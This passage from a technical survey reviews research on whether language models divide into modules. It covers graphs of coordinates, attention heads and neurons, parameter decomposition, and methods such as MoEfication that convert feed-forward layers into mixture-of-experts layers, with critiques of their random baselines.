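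The coarse Jacobian may score this high only because coordinates persist from layer to layer. After the first few layers, an untrained OLMo layer passes the residual stream on almost unchanged, so each community stays nearly the same.

In OLMo, training did increase the influence of boundary coordinates, which have links to several communities. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how strongly a small change in such a coordinate affects the layer's output. Before training, boundary coordinates were no different from coordinates with links to only one community. By step 471,000 they had significantly larger effects in 14 of the 32 layers, and by the end of pretraining in 24. Llama showed the same pattern in 16 of its 32 layers. In Gemma, boundary coordinates had larger effects in 4 of 42 layers and smaller effects in 13.

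The differences are modest (a median of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the final OLMo model), and the number of significant layers depends heavily on the algorithm used to find communities. Three other algorithms gave 4, 8 and 12 significant layers in OLMo instead of 24, and 1, 3 and 15 in Llama instead of 16.

A correlation graph is sparse by construction, and averaging over real texts handles connections that change with the input. But the graph depends on the stream's axes even more than a weight graph does. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the new coordinates have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a correlation of 0. Rotating the stream to its principal components removes the correlations between all the coordinates at once. Llama could compute the same function in those coordinates, and its correlation graph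 would have no edges to cluster.

Keeping 20 links per coordinate also produces a graph even if the coordinates are unrelated. With 4,096 unrelated coordinates and 1,000 passages, each coordinate's 20 strongest correlations would be about 0.09 or more by chance. The study uses random groups to test whether the communities match the Jacobian, but this test doesn't show how many communities pure noise would produce.

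### Attention heads as nodes

Using attention heads as nodes avoids the question of axes, and there are few enough heads to compare every pair. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, built head graphs from activity. While a model answered ten school mathematics problems, they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every new token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information the two current lengths give about the next two, and split that information into parts. They built one graph's edges from the part available only from both heads together, which they call composition, and another's from the part available from either head alone, which they call preservation.

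They compared the graphs using Newman's modularity, the general form of the measure Q. With *wᵢⱼ* for the weight of an edge, *dᵢ* for the degree of a node, and *m* for the total edge weight,

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}}\left(w_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)$$

Modularity, Q, is the share of edge weight inside the groups minus the share expected if the edges were placed at random and every node kept its degree. In the six-neuron network, 16 of the 20 units of edge weight lie inside the two groups, a share of 0.8. The expected share is 0.5, so Q is 0.3.

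In five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the preservation graph tended to be more modular and the composition graph more evenly connected, though the contrast was weaker in Gemma. The study gives no random baseline and treats the graphs as supplementary because the results depend on how they are built. The difference is also to be expected, because if head A resembles head B and B resembles C, then A usually resembles C, so a graph of shared information tends to form clusters whatever the heads do. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) also links heads by the similarity of their activity, measured on their query vectors, but uses the graph to calculate a small-world index, which does not divide the heads into modules.

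In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang built a graph of attention heads from weights alone. Wang calculated composition scores for every pair of an earlier and a later head, separately for the later head's queries, keys and values. In GPT-2 small, 47 percent of the scores were significantly above the chance level for randomly oriented heads, so Wang applied a stricter test and kept only scores that stood out from others of the same type and layer distance. This left 1,051 of 28,512 scores, which form a graph connecting 133 of the 144 heads through 717 links.

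The Louvain algorithm, which searches for the partition with the highest Q, split these heads into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, with a Q of 0.283. That is about what a random graph would give. For a random graph with *n* nodes and a share *p* of all possible links, a standard approximation of the highest Q is

$$Q\approx 0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

With 133 nodes and 717 of 8,778 possible links, the approximation gives 0.28. It doesn't account for link weights or the fact that heads in the same layer can't be linked, so a shuffled copy of the graph would be a better comparison. Still, a Q of 0.283 is not by itself evidence of communities.

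Better evidence comes from what one community does. Five of GPT-2 small's heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The algorithm put all five in the same community of 30 heads in each of ten runs, although Wang built the graph without using any information about behaviour. Wang then gave models 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat and measured how much better they predicted the second copy. The table shows how much of this gain disappeared when Wang froze a set of heads at their average output.

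| Model | Heads in the community | Community frozen | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
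| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result is clearest in the two smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 medium, freezing the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7 percent of the gain, while freezing the rest of the community removed 75.4 percent. The community therefore includes backup heads that a search for individual induction heads would miss. GPT-Neo is so fragile that freezing random heads did nearly as much damage as freezing the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43 percent of all heads, too many to count as a small module, and half of the 443 heads in the layer-matched control also belonged to the community.

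Wang tested only the community with the induction heads, because its function was known in advance. The other four communities in GPT-2 small could be arbitrary. The map shows which connections the weights allow, but the attention patterns determine which of them the model uses on a given text. The result is still good evidence that clustering a transformer's weights, with heads as the nodes, can find a functional group.

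### Neurons linked through a narrow channel

Wang also compared GPT-2 small's feed-forward neurons by taking the cosine between one neuron's output vector and a later neuron's input vector, which is the virtual weight with both vectors scaled to length 1. Across the 623 million pairs, the spread of the cosines was within 3 percent of what random directions would give, so most of the connections look accidental.

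But 140,927 pairs had an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, and chance would produce only about 14. The 2,066 pairs above 0.5 also had more strongly correlated activity, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. A graph with only the 140,927 pairs as edges would average fewer than eight edges per neuron, so it would be easy to cluster. Wang did not divide the neurons into groups, so it is still unknown whether these connections form modules.

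Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, did measure the modularity of such a graph, in a language model of their own design. The Dragon Hatchling performs about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size. The version they analysed has 32,768 neurons. A matrix *E* compresses the neurons' activity *z* into 256 numbers, a matrix *D* expands these back to one value per neuron, and ReLU removes the negative values:

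$$z\mapsto \mathrm{ReLU}(DEz)$$

The product *G* = *DE* therefore contains a weight from every neuron to every other. Kosowski and colleagues liken this step to going from the neurons of one transformer feed-forward layer to those of the next, skipping attention. In that comparison, *G* corresponds to a matrix of virtual weights and the 256 numbers to the residual stream.

Representing so many connections in 256 dimensions adds noise to *G*. Kosowski and colleagues argue that the noise is roughly normally distributed, so the largest positive entries should mostly represent learned connections. They split the neurons into four sets of 8,192, which divides *G* into 16 blocks, and trained five models from different random seeds. In each model, 12 of the 16 had the expected excess of large positive entries.

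They then studied one block they considered representative, keeping only entries above a threshold. Its modularity was positive and stayed nearly constant as they lowered the threshold until more than a million entries remained. At that density, the modularity of random graphs and of products of random low-rank matrices had fallen to about zero.

The low-rank baseline makes this a stronger test than shuffling *G*, because it keeps the 256-number limit. The result shows that neurons in a language model can form communities even when all their signals pass through a narrow shared channel. However, it relies on one block and on large positive weights. Turner, Wu and Batson found that a virtual weight's size is an unreliable guide to its importance. The number of connections per neuron was also very uneven, so a baseline with the same unevenness would be more convincing.

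Kosowski and colleagues did not remove communities to see what they do. Their model also differs from a transformer in ways that may matter. Its activity is sparse and never negative, and its layers all use the same matrices, so one graph describes every layer.

### Grouping texts instead of components

If a model has separate parts for different kinds of text, its activity should differ from one kind of text to another. In 2022, an exploratory project tested this idea on OPT-125M and OPT-2.7B, two open language models from Meta. The researchers compared the models' internal vectors at ten positions in each of four news articles, three machine learning papers and three pieces of code. In the last layers of the smaller model, the vectors for the machine learning papers resembled one another, as did those for the samples of Linux code. The middle layers showed little clear pattern, and the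 researchers found no strong evidence for or against modularity.

Comparing the texts' vectors could hardly have shown whether different kinds of text use different parts of the model. Similar texts share vocabulary, so their vectors may be similar even if every text uses the whole model. Recording which heads and neurons become active on each kind of text would have been a more direct test.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped 780,000 tokens in context by how Pythia-14M processes them. They made small changes to the model's trained weights and estimated how each attention head's behaviour covaried with the loss on each token. This gave each token a list of numbers, one per head. They linked tokens with similar lists and searched for groups with low conductance, the term each group contributes to the n-cut.

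The search found 510 clusters. One contains the exponent 2 in formulas, and another contains words such as "thus" and "therefore". Half the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Because this graph's nodes are tokens, it avoids the problem of the residual stream's axes, but it also doesn't divide the model into modules. Two clusters of tokens could depend on exactly the same heads in different proportions.

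### New axes and new components

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) deals with arbitrary axes by looking for new ones along which features interact as little as possible. The method drops directions that have no effect on later layers, then aligns the remaining axes with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between neighbouring layers. The features become the nodes of a graph, and the edges measure how strongly each feature influences those in the next layer.

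The singular value decomposition *J* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ shows how a choice of axes can make the connections in a single linear map *J* sparse. If the columns of *V* are the input axes and the columns of *U* are the output axes, the map becomes the diagonal matrix Σ, and each input feature affects only one output feature. Because this works for any matrix, finding sparse connections across one layer is not evidence of structure in the model. Such evidence would require one set of axes that gives sparse connections both into and out of a layer, for many different inputs.

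The method found sparser interactions than principal component analysis did in a small model trained on addition with remainders and in a CIFAR-10 image classifier. It brought no substantial improvement in language models, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that it was not yet suitable for large ones. Superposition is one likely obstacle, because 768 axes cannot give more than 768 features an axis each.

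Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one such method in 2025, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It writes all of a network's weights θ as a sum of components,

$$\theta=\sum_c P_c$$

where each component *P_c* has an entry for every weight in the network and can therefore span several layers. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to be needed only a few at a time for any one input. Later that year, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey split each weight matrix into pieces of rank one, and learned which pieces each input needs by randomly removing the others. In toy models whose mechanisms were known in advance, both methods recovered those mechanisms.

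A rank-one piece reads from one direction and writes to another. Rotating the residual stream rotates these directions but leaves the piece otherwise unchanged, so the choice of axes doesn't matter.

Parameter decomposition can succeed on a network that has no good partition, because it can divide a single neuron's weights among many components, while clustering must put the whole neuron in one group. Finding modules in the weight-graph sense would require a further step, such as grouping the components needed for the same inputs and checking that the groups interact little.

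### If single neurons are interpretable after all

Two publications from late 2026 challenge an assumption behind much of the search for new units, that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

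If these findings hold widely, feed-forward neurons are sensible nodes, and a group of them could be described by listing what each neuron does. The findings would also fit the earlier result of Arora and colleagues that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

A neuron with one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative may belong in two groups, so a researcher might need to give it two nodes. The usual weight graph merges the two jobs by using a single node and ignoring the signs of the weights. The Anthropic finding concerns what a neuron contributes at any one time, so the neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts, and a fixed partition would have to group it by only one of them.

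Neither finding implies that the neurons form modules. Every neuron could have a single clear meaning and still send signals to thousands of others in every later layer. Two functions can be separable even if no grouping of neurons shows it, as in the recurrent networks of Saha, Bergen and Khosla. Even when neurons are interpretable, the stream's coordinates remain arbitrary, and the neurons' input and output vectors still overlap by accident.

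## Grouping feed-forward neurons into experts

Researchers can also group neurons without using any weights between them. Zhang and colleagues' method, MoEfication, splits the neurons of one feed-forward layer into equal-sized groups based on either their input weights from the residual stream or when they are active. Each group becomes one expert in a mixture-of-experts layer. The aim is to save computation. Zhang and colleagues also took the method's success as evidence that feed-forward layers contain functional groups, but their control with random groups limits the strength of this evidence.

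### The algorithm

MoEfication relies on sparse activation, where only a few neurons respond to any one input. In a layer with ReLU, an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so skipping it doesn't change the layer's output. Zhang and colleagues counted the active neurons in Google's T5 language models, which use ReLU. T5-Large has 700 million parameters and 4,096 neurons per feed-forward layer. On MNLI, a task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, an average of 2.44 percent of its neurons were active, or about 100 per layer. A network with random weights would activate about half. Larger T5 models were sparser than smaller ones, with 1.52 percent of neurons active in the largest and 4.18 percent in the smallest before fine-tuning.

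The method first divides each layer into experts of 32 neurons, which gives T5-Large 128 experts per layer. Routing among smaller experts would take more computation, and larger experts would contain more inactive neurons. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of grouping the neurons.

1. Balanced k-means sorts the neurons' input vectors into clusters of equal size, on the assumption that neurons with similar input vectors respond to similar inputs.
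2. The co-activation graph has a node for each neuron in the layer. Write *hᵢ(x)* for the weighted input of neuron *i* on stream vector *x*, before ReLU. The edge between neurons *i* and *j* has the weight

$$w_{ij}=\sum_{x}h_i(x)\,h_j(x)\,\mathbf{1}\left[h_i(x)>0\ \text{and}\ h_j(x)>0\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if both neurons are active and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over inputs from the task's training data. A standard partitioning algorithm divides the neurons into equal groups, keeping the edge weight between groups low. It merges strongly linked neurons into larger nodes, repeatedly splits the graph in two, and then swaps single neurons between groups to reduce that weight further.

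The router is a small network with one hidden layer that predicts each expert's total activity from the stream vector. The feed-forward layer then computes only the experts with the highest predictions. Training one router on nearly 500,000 stream vectors took a few minutes. Zhang and colleagues also tested an ideal router, which computes every neuron and then keeps the experts with the highest actual activity. This saves no computation, but it let them judge the quality of the groups separately from the quality of the router's predictions.

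### A layer with four neurons

Take a stream with two coordinates and a layer of four ReLU neurons without biases. Their input vectors are *k₁* = (2, −1), *k₂* = (−1, 2), *k₃* = (1, −1) and *k₄* = (−1, 1). On three inputs, the neurons have these activities:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

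Neurons 1 and 3 are active together on the first input, so their edge has weight 2 × 1 = 2. Neurons 2 and 4 also have an edge of weight 2, and neurons 1 and 2 have one of weight 1. The best split into pairs is {1, 3} and {2, 4}, which cuts only the edge of weight 1. K-means finds the same pairs, because *k₁* lies at distance 1 from *k₃* and more than 3 from *k₂* and *k₄*.

An ideal router keeps the most active pair for each input. The activities in the table add up to 8. With the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the router keeps 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 of the 8. With {1, 2} and {3, 4} it keeps 6, and with {1, 4} and {2, 3} it keeps 5. With a randomly chosen split, it therefore keeps 6 on average, while a router that picked pairs at random would keep 4 on average. Most of the improvement over random picking comes from selecting pairs by which neurons are active, and good groups add a little more.

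### What the grouping adds in T5-Large

The same pattern appears in the real model. Zhang and colleagues kept 20 percent of the neurons for each token and tested T5-Large on MNLI, SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive) and RACE (reading comprehension). The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Groups | Router | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | none | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
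| Random | ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| K-means | ideal | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Co-activation | ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random | learned | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| K-means | learned | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Co-activation | learned | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

With an ideal router, grouping neurons at random lowers the MNLI score by only 2.2 points. Random groups don't reflect how the layer is organised, so most of the saving in computation must come from sparse activation. A rough calculation shows why random groups do so well. If 100 active neurons were scattered at random over 128 experts, about 58 experts would contain none and only about 23 would contain two or more. The best 26 experts, a fifth of the total, would hold roughly 56 percent of the active neurons, compared with 20 percent for 26 experts chosen at random. Since some neurons are much more active than others, the best experts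 would hold an even larger share of the total activity.

Grouping neurons by co-activation still reduces the loss on MNLI, from 2.2 points to 0.4 with the ideal router and from 5.4 to 2.0 with the learned one. The reduction is larger with the learned router, probably because a group whose neurons respond to similar inputs is easier to predict.

The split that Zhang and colleagues call random cuts the neurons into blocks of 32 in the order the model stores them. This should be equivalent to a random split, because ordinary training does not treat neighbouring neurons differently from others. But it is a single split, so the results do not show how much accuracy varies between random splits.

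Results from a cruder router are further evidence that the co-activation groups are coherent. This router represents each expert by the input vector of one neuron picked at random from the group, and chooses the experts whose vectors best match the stream. On MNLI, where guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent, it scored 36.3 percent with random groups, 36.4 with k-means groups and 68.5 with co-activation groups. A single neuron must therefore be a fair guide to when the rest of its co-activation group is active. K-means looks for neurons with similar input vectors, but it may have done poorly here because few of the vectors are very similar. They have 1,024 entries each, and random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

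Across ten language tasks, the version with co-activation groups and a learned router lost 1.5 points on average. Lightly retraining the layers' output weights reduced the drop to 0.3 points.

### General and specialised experts

The model uses its experts very unevenly. Zhang and colleagues split each feed-forward layer of T5-Small, the smallest model in the family, into 64 experts and again kept 20 percent of them for each input. On SST-2, the router selected some experts for more than 80 percent of inputs and others for fewer than 10 percent, whereas even use would put each at 20 percent. In the last encoder layer, the inputs to each of the most used experts were hardly more similar to one another than to other experts' inputs, while the inputs to each of the least used experts formed tight clusters.

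The co-activation formula probably contributes to this, because it doesn't correct for how often each neuron is active. Suppose two unrelated neurons are each active on half of all tokens, always with activity 1. They are active together on 25 percent of tokens by chance. Two other neurons that are active only on the same 1 percent of tokens, also with activity 1, have an edge 25 times weaker. The formula therefore tends to group frequently active neurons together even if they are unrelated. Newman's modularity avoids this by subtracting the edge weight expected by chance.

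### Why an expert is not a structural module

No weights connect neurons within a feed-forward layer, so an expert cannot have strong internal connections in a weight graph. Its neurons belong together because they have similar input weights or are active at the same time. These two criteria can conflict with a weight graph. In the four-neuron example, *k₃* is exactly −*k₄*, so neurons 3 and 4 are never active together and MoEfication separates them. But a graph that ignores signs gives both neurons the same input edges, so it provides no reason to separate them.

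MoEfication also ignores neurons' output vectors when grouping them, so two neurons in the same expert may have unrelated output vectors, and neurons in different experts may have similar ones. Every expert can read from and write to the whole residual stream, and the method does not limit how experts interact. Zhang and colleagues also partition each layer separately, so nothing links an expert in layer 3 to any expert in layer 4.

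The method avoids the problem of the stream's arbitrary axes. Rotating the stream preserves the distances between the neurons' input vectors, so the best k-means groups stay the same. It also preserves the neurons' activities, so the co-activation graph doesn't change either.

A smaller ambiguity comes from the scale of the weights. If a researcher multiplies the input vector and bias of a ReLU neuron by 10 and divides its output vector by 10, the model computes exactly the same function. But the neuron's input vector moves far from its neighbours, and all its co-activation edges become 10 times heavier. Either change could move it to another group. Absorbing the learned scales of the normalization step into the input weights also changes the distances that k-means uses, but not the co-activation graph.

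The co-activation graph can have strong clusters of its own. For T5-Large on SST-2, Zhang and colleagues report that less than 0.1 percent of the edges in each decoder layer crossed between experts. This is less impressive than it looks, because the decoder only has to produce a short label on this task, so its inputs vary very little. They do not compare the graph with a shuffled one.

### Activation functions without exact zeros

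Current language models rarely use ReLU. BERT, for example, uses GELU, which gives negative inputs a small output instead of zero. Zhang and colleagues converted BERT by replacing GELU with ReLU and training it for another 400 steps, which lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points on two tasks. The converted model needed 30 to 40 percent of its neurons to keep 97 percent of its performance, a larger share than T5 needed.

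Gated layers have since largely replaced both designs, as *Prox* (2026) notes, and the most common version, SwiGLU, is standard in the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models. A gated neuron has two input vectors, *gᵢ* and *uᵢ*, and the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

In SwiGLU, *f* is the SiLU function, *f*(*z*) = *z* / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). It equals about −0.27 at *z* = −1 and −0.03 at *z* = −5, so strongly negative inputs give outputs close to zero but not exactly zero. Hardly any neuron is therefore completely inactive, and leaving one out nearly always changes the result a little.

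Switching such a model to ReLU can restore the zeros. *Stochastic activations* (2025) found that fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU made about 80 percent of its activations zero. However, the model performed poorly unless earlier training had randomly varied the activation function.

The alternative is to define inactivity by its effect on the model's performance. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. They define critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99 percent of its performance. It tended to rise with model size in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, so large gated models also have many neurons that contribute little to a given token. But it varied considerably from task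 to task, so it is risky to choose groups from a small sample of text.

Gating also makes routing harder. A neuron's final activity is the product of two projections of the stream, so most of the computation is done before that activity is available. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) therefore uses one of the two projections as an earlier signal to decide which neurons to compute.

### Converting large language models

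Several research groups have adapted the idea to gated models with billions of parameters. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) counts how often each neuron in Llama-2 7B is among the 1,000 most active of the 11,008 in its layer. Most neurons ranked in the top 1,000 for about 7 percent of tokens, but some did for nearly all of them. The method puts the most frequently active neurons into shared experts that are always on, and clusters the others by when they are active. The router uses the most typical neuron in each cluster to estimate the activity of the rest of the cluster.

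The set of highly active neurons is fairly stable across subjects. When Pei and colleagues selected this set separately on mathematics, science and code, the selections overlapped by 80 to 86 percent. This supports the finding in T5 that some groups of neurons are general and others specialised.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*, follow a similar plan but let the size of the shared part differ between layers. They found that neurons in the middle layers vary more from task to task than those in the first and last layers.

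*DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) learns how to group the neurons instead of clustering them. Every neuron has an adjustable score for every expert, and an algorithm turns the scores into groups of exactly 128 neurons. Training adjusts the scores and the router together to keep the converted model's predictions close to the original's, while the original weights stay frozen. Unlike MoEfication, this method takes output vectors into account. *Spectral-MoE* (Broveak, Kubicka and Tambe, 2026) builds on it and lets the number of active experts vary between layers and tokens.

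The table gives average accuracy on sets of mostly multiple-choice tests. The sets differ between papers, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The table lists the share of neurons that remain active, because "25 percent sparsity" means 75 percent active neurons in some of these papers and 25 percent in another.

| Conversion | Model | Neurons active | Retraining of the weights | Original accuracy | Converted accuracy |
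|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | 75% | 4 million tokens | 68.9 | 63.4 |
| Pei and colleagues | Llama-2 70B | 75% | 4 million tokens | 76.6 | 70.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | 75% | none | 72.8 | 60.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 200 billion tokens | 72.5 | 63.5 |
| Bamba and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | none | 80.6 | 72.3 |
| Bamba and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 1.2 billion tokens | 80.6 | 73.4 |
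| Bamba and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | 25% | 7 billion tokens | 79.4 | 71.0 |
| Broveak and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | none | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Broveak and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | none | 80.6 | 56.0 |

These losses are much larger than those in T5. Bamba and colleagues describe their result as keeping 90 percent of the original performance with half of the neurons, but guessing would score about 37.5 percent on their six tests. The Qwen model with frozen weights kept about 81 percent of its advantage over guessing.

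Part of the difference from T5 may come from the activation function. The tests also differ. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned T5 for one task at a time and built the groups and routers using that task's data, while the newer conversions have to work on all kinds of text.

Retraining can teach a model new things as well as repair the damage, so the average score after retraining is a poor measure of how well the original computation survived. Zhao and colleagues converted OLMo-7B, an open model, with 200 billion tokens of retraining, and its average fell only from 60.8 to 58.9. But its score on a test of general knowledge rose from 30.7 to 45.0, while its score on everyday reasoning about how a text continues fell from 77.1 to 61.2.

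### Random groups in the newer conversions

The evidence from random groups is mixed. LLaMA-MoE, a 2024 conversion, was retrained on about 200 billion tokens. *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025) reports that LLaMA-MoE's developers compared several ways of splitting the neurons and found that a random split worked best. With that much retraining, the experts can develop new roles, so the original groups may hardly matter.

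Random groups do very badly with little retraining. Pei and colleagues tested LLaMA-MoE's method, which groups neurons at random, on Llama-2 7B with 75 percent of neurons active and only 4 million tokens of retraining. It scored 49.4 percent on a test with two options per question and 25.8 percent on one with four, which is no better than guessing. Their own method scored 74.3 and 69.4 percent. However, LLaMA-MoE also starts with an untrained router, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the groups.

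In another comparison, Pei and colleagues tested the router separately from the groups. MoEfication with k-means groups scored 35.2 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question. Replacing its router with theirs raised the score to 37.3, and replacing the groups as well raised it to 44.0. The last step adds both new clusters and shared experts, so either could explain the gain. They write that they left out co-activation groups because k-means had worked better in the original study, but the two performed about equally well in the T5 results.

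Bamba and colleagues ran a comparison closer to the T5 control. They converted a single late layer of Llama-2 7B, using the same expert size and number of active experts for every method. The mean squared error of the layer's output was 10.62 with random groups, 0.61 with the groups of Pei and colleagues, and 0.29 with learned groups. The ratios were similar for Llama-3 8B. Grouping evidently matters a great deal in this layer, but one layer may not be typical, and a few very large activities can dominate a squared error.

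They also ran a cleaner comparison on attention heads, dividing the 28 heads in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B into 14 pairs and keeping 7 pairs for each token. With the same training, random pairs scored 46.2 percent on average and learned pairs scored 64.1, compared with 80.6 for the full model. So the choice of groups can matter much more than it did in T5, at least for heads.

### How definite the groups are

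Learned groups give better accuracy, but this doesn't show that each neuron naturally belongs to one group. When Broveak and colleagues converted Llama-2 7B, an average of 8.9 percent of the neurons outside the shared expert changed groups at each of the last 500 training steps. The share dropped to 0.3 percent only at the end, when the learning rate had fallen almost to zero. Some of this movement is noise from training, and because every expert has a fixed size, moving one neuron forces another to move. But if the layers had sharp boundaries, most neurons would probably have settled earlier.

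Broveak and colleagues also ranked the experts for each token by estimated contribution and compared the top-ranked experts with those the trained router chose. Only half of the choices matched, yet the router's experts had 88 percent as much estimated contribution as the top-ranked ones. Quite different sets of experts can therefore carry nearly the same activity.

Forcing neurons into groups also lowers test scores. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3 8B in which individual neurons were selected for each token using the actual gate values. With 50 percent of neurons active, it averaged 68.2 percent, while their grouped version averaged 60.4 percent on the same tests with 75 percent active. The comparison unfairly favors individual selection, which uses values that the grouped version's router can only estimate. Still, the loss should be smaller in a layer whose neurons fell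 neatly into groups.

Some conversions don't form meaningful groups or don't strictly partition the neurons. *Dense to MoE Adaptation for Compact Vision Language Action Policies* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, cuts each layer into consecutive blocks of neurons, much like the control in MoEfication, and relies on training for the rest. *REACT* (2026), which converts image-generating transformers, uses co-activation to choose the neurons of its shared expert but can copy any other neuron into several experts, so its experts can overlap.

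## Testing whether neuron groups have their own functions

Neurons in a feed-forward layer can form groups that are active together even if no group has its own function. If the groups do have functions, the neurons most useful for one function should be concentrated in a few groups, and damaging those groups should impair that function much more than others. Several models show this concentration. The selective impairment is clearest for small sets of neurons that researchers chose for a particular task, and there is much less evidence for it in groups made by dividing up a whole layer.

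### Where the specialised neurons are

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues studied T5 and the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with much the same architecture (*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, 2023). They drew up 576 yes-or-no questions about texts, which they call sub-functions. Of these, 529 are semantic, each about which of two senses a word has in a sentence. Another 39 are about knowledge, each covering one type of fact, such as a person's place of birth. For these, the model sees true statements mixed with false ones that contain a swapped name. The last 8 come from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

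Zhang and colleagues gave each neuron a score for each sub-function, called its predictivity. They ranked the texts by the neuron's highest activation in each, from highest to lowest, and calculated the average precision of the ranking. For each text whose answer is yes, they calculated the share of yes texts among all texts ranked at least as high, then averaged these shares. If a neuron ranks four texts in the order yes, no, yes, no, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so its predictivity is 0.83. It would be 1 if both yes texts came first.

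For each sub-function, the researchers marked the 1 percent of neurons in each layer with the highest predictivity. In untrained models, the top neurons for two different sub-functions overlapped by about 1 percent, the level expected by chance. The overlap was larger in trained models, especially between sub-functions of the same kind. Neurons therefore specialise to some degree, although some have high predictivity for both facts and tasks.

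To test whether groups of neurons specialise too, Zhang and colleagues divided each layer into 16 groups. For T5 they used MoEfication, which groups neurons that respond to similar inputs, and for the Switch Transformer they used the model's own experts. They counted the top neurons in each group and added up the counts for all sub-functions of the same kind. They call a group a functional expert if randomly placed neurons would reach its count less than 0.1% of the time. The table gives functional experts as a share of all groups.

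| Model | Groups | Semantic | Knowledge | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untrained | random | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| T5 | random | 0.252 | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| T5 | MoEfication | 0.338 | 0.214 | 0.120 |
| Switch Transformer | random | 0.226 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| Switch Transformer | its own experts | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.219 |

The real groups did better than random ones for all three kinds of function. T5's functional experts also contained 2.0 to 3.3 times as many top neurons as an even spread would give them, while random groups contained at most 1.2 times as many.

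About a quarter of T5's random groups pass the semantic test, though only about one in a thousand should. The test treats the sub-functions as independent, but in a trained model the same neuron can be among the best for many of them. For example, in a layer with 1,600 neurons in 16 equal groups, each of the 529 semantic sub-functions has 16 top neurons, so the average group has a count of 529, and a count of about 598 is enough to pass. A neuron that is among the best for 100 sub-functions raises its group's count to about 618, so one such neuron can make a random group qualify as a functional expert. There are only eight task sub-functions, so one neuron can add at most eight to its group's count in the task test. That is too little to make the group pass on its own, and random groups almost never pass this test.

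The significance level therefore means little here, and we can't use the table to determine which kind of function is most modular. The comparison with random groups is still sound, because both groupings contain the same neurons.

### Similar inputs give similar scores

Comparing T5's groups with random groups is the right way to test whether top neurons are more concentrated than they would be by chance. But this comparison is not enough to show that the groups are modules, because MoEfication produces part of the concentration by grouping neurons with similar input vectors. Two neurons with the same input vector and bias are equally active on every text, so they have the same predictivity for all 576 sub-functions. Neurons with similar input vectors will usually have similar predictivity. Grouping them together therefore tends to put the best neurons for a given sub-function in the same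 group, whether or not the group does anything as a unit.

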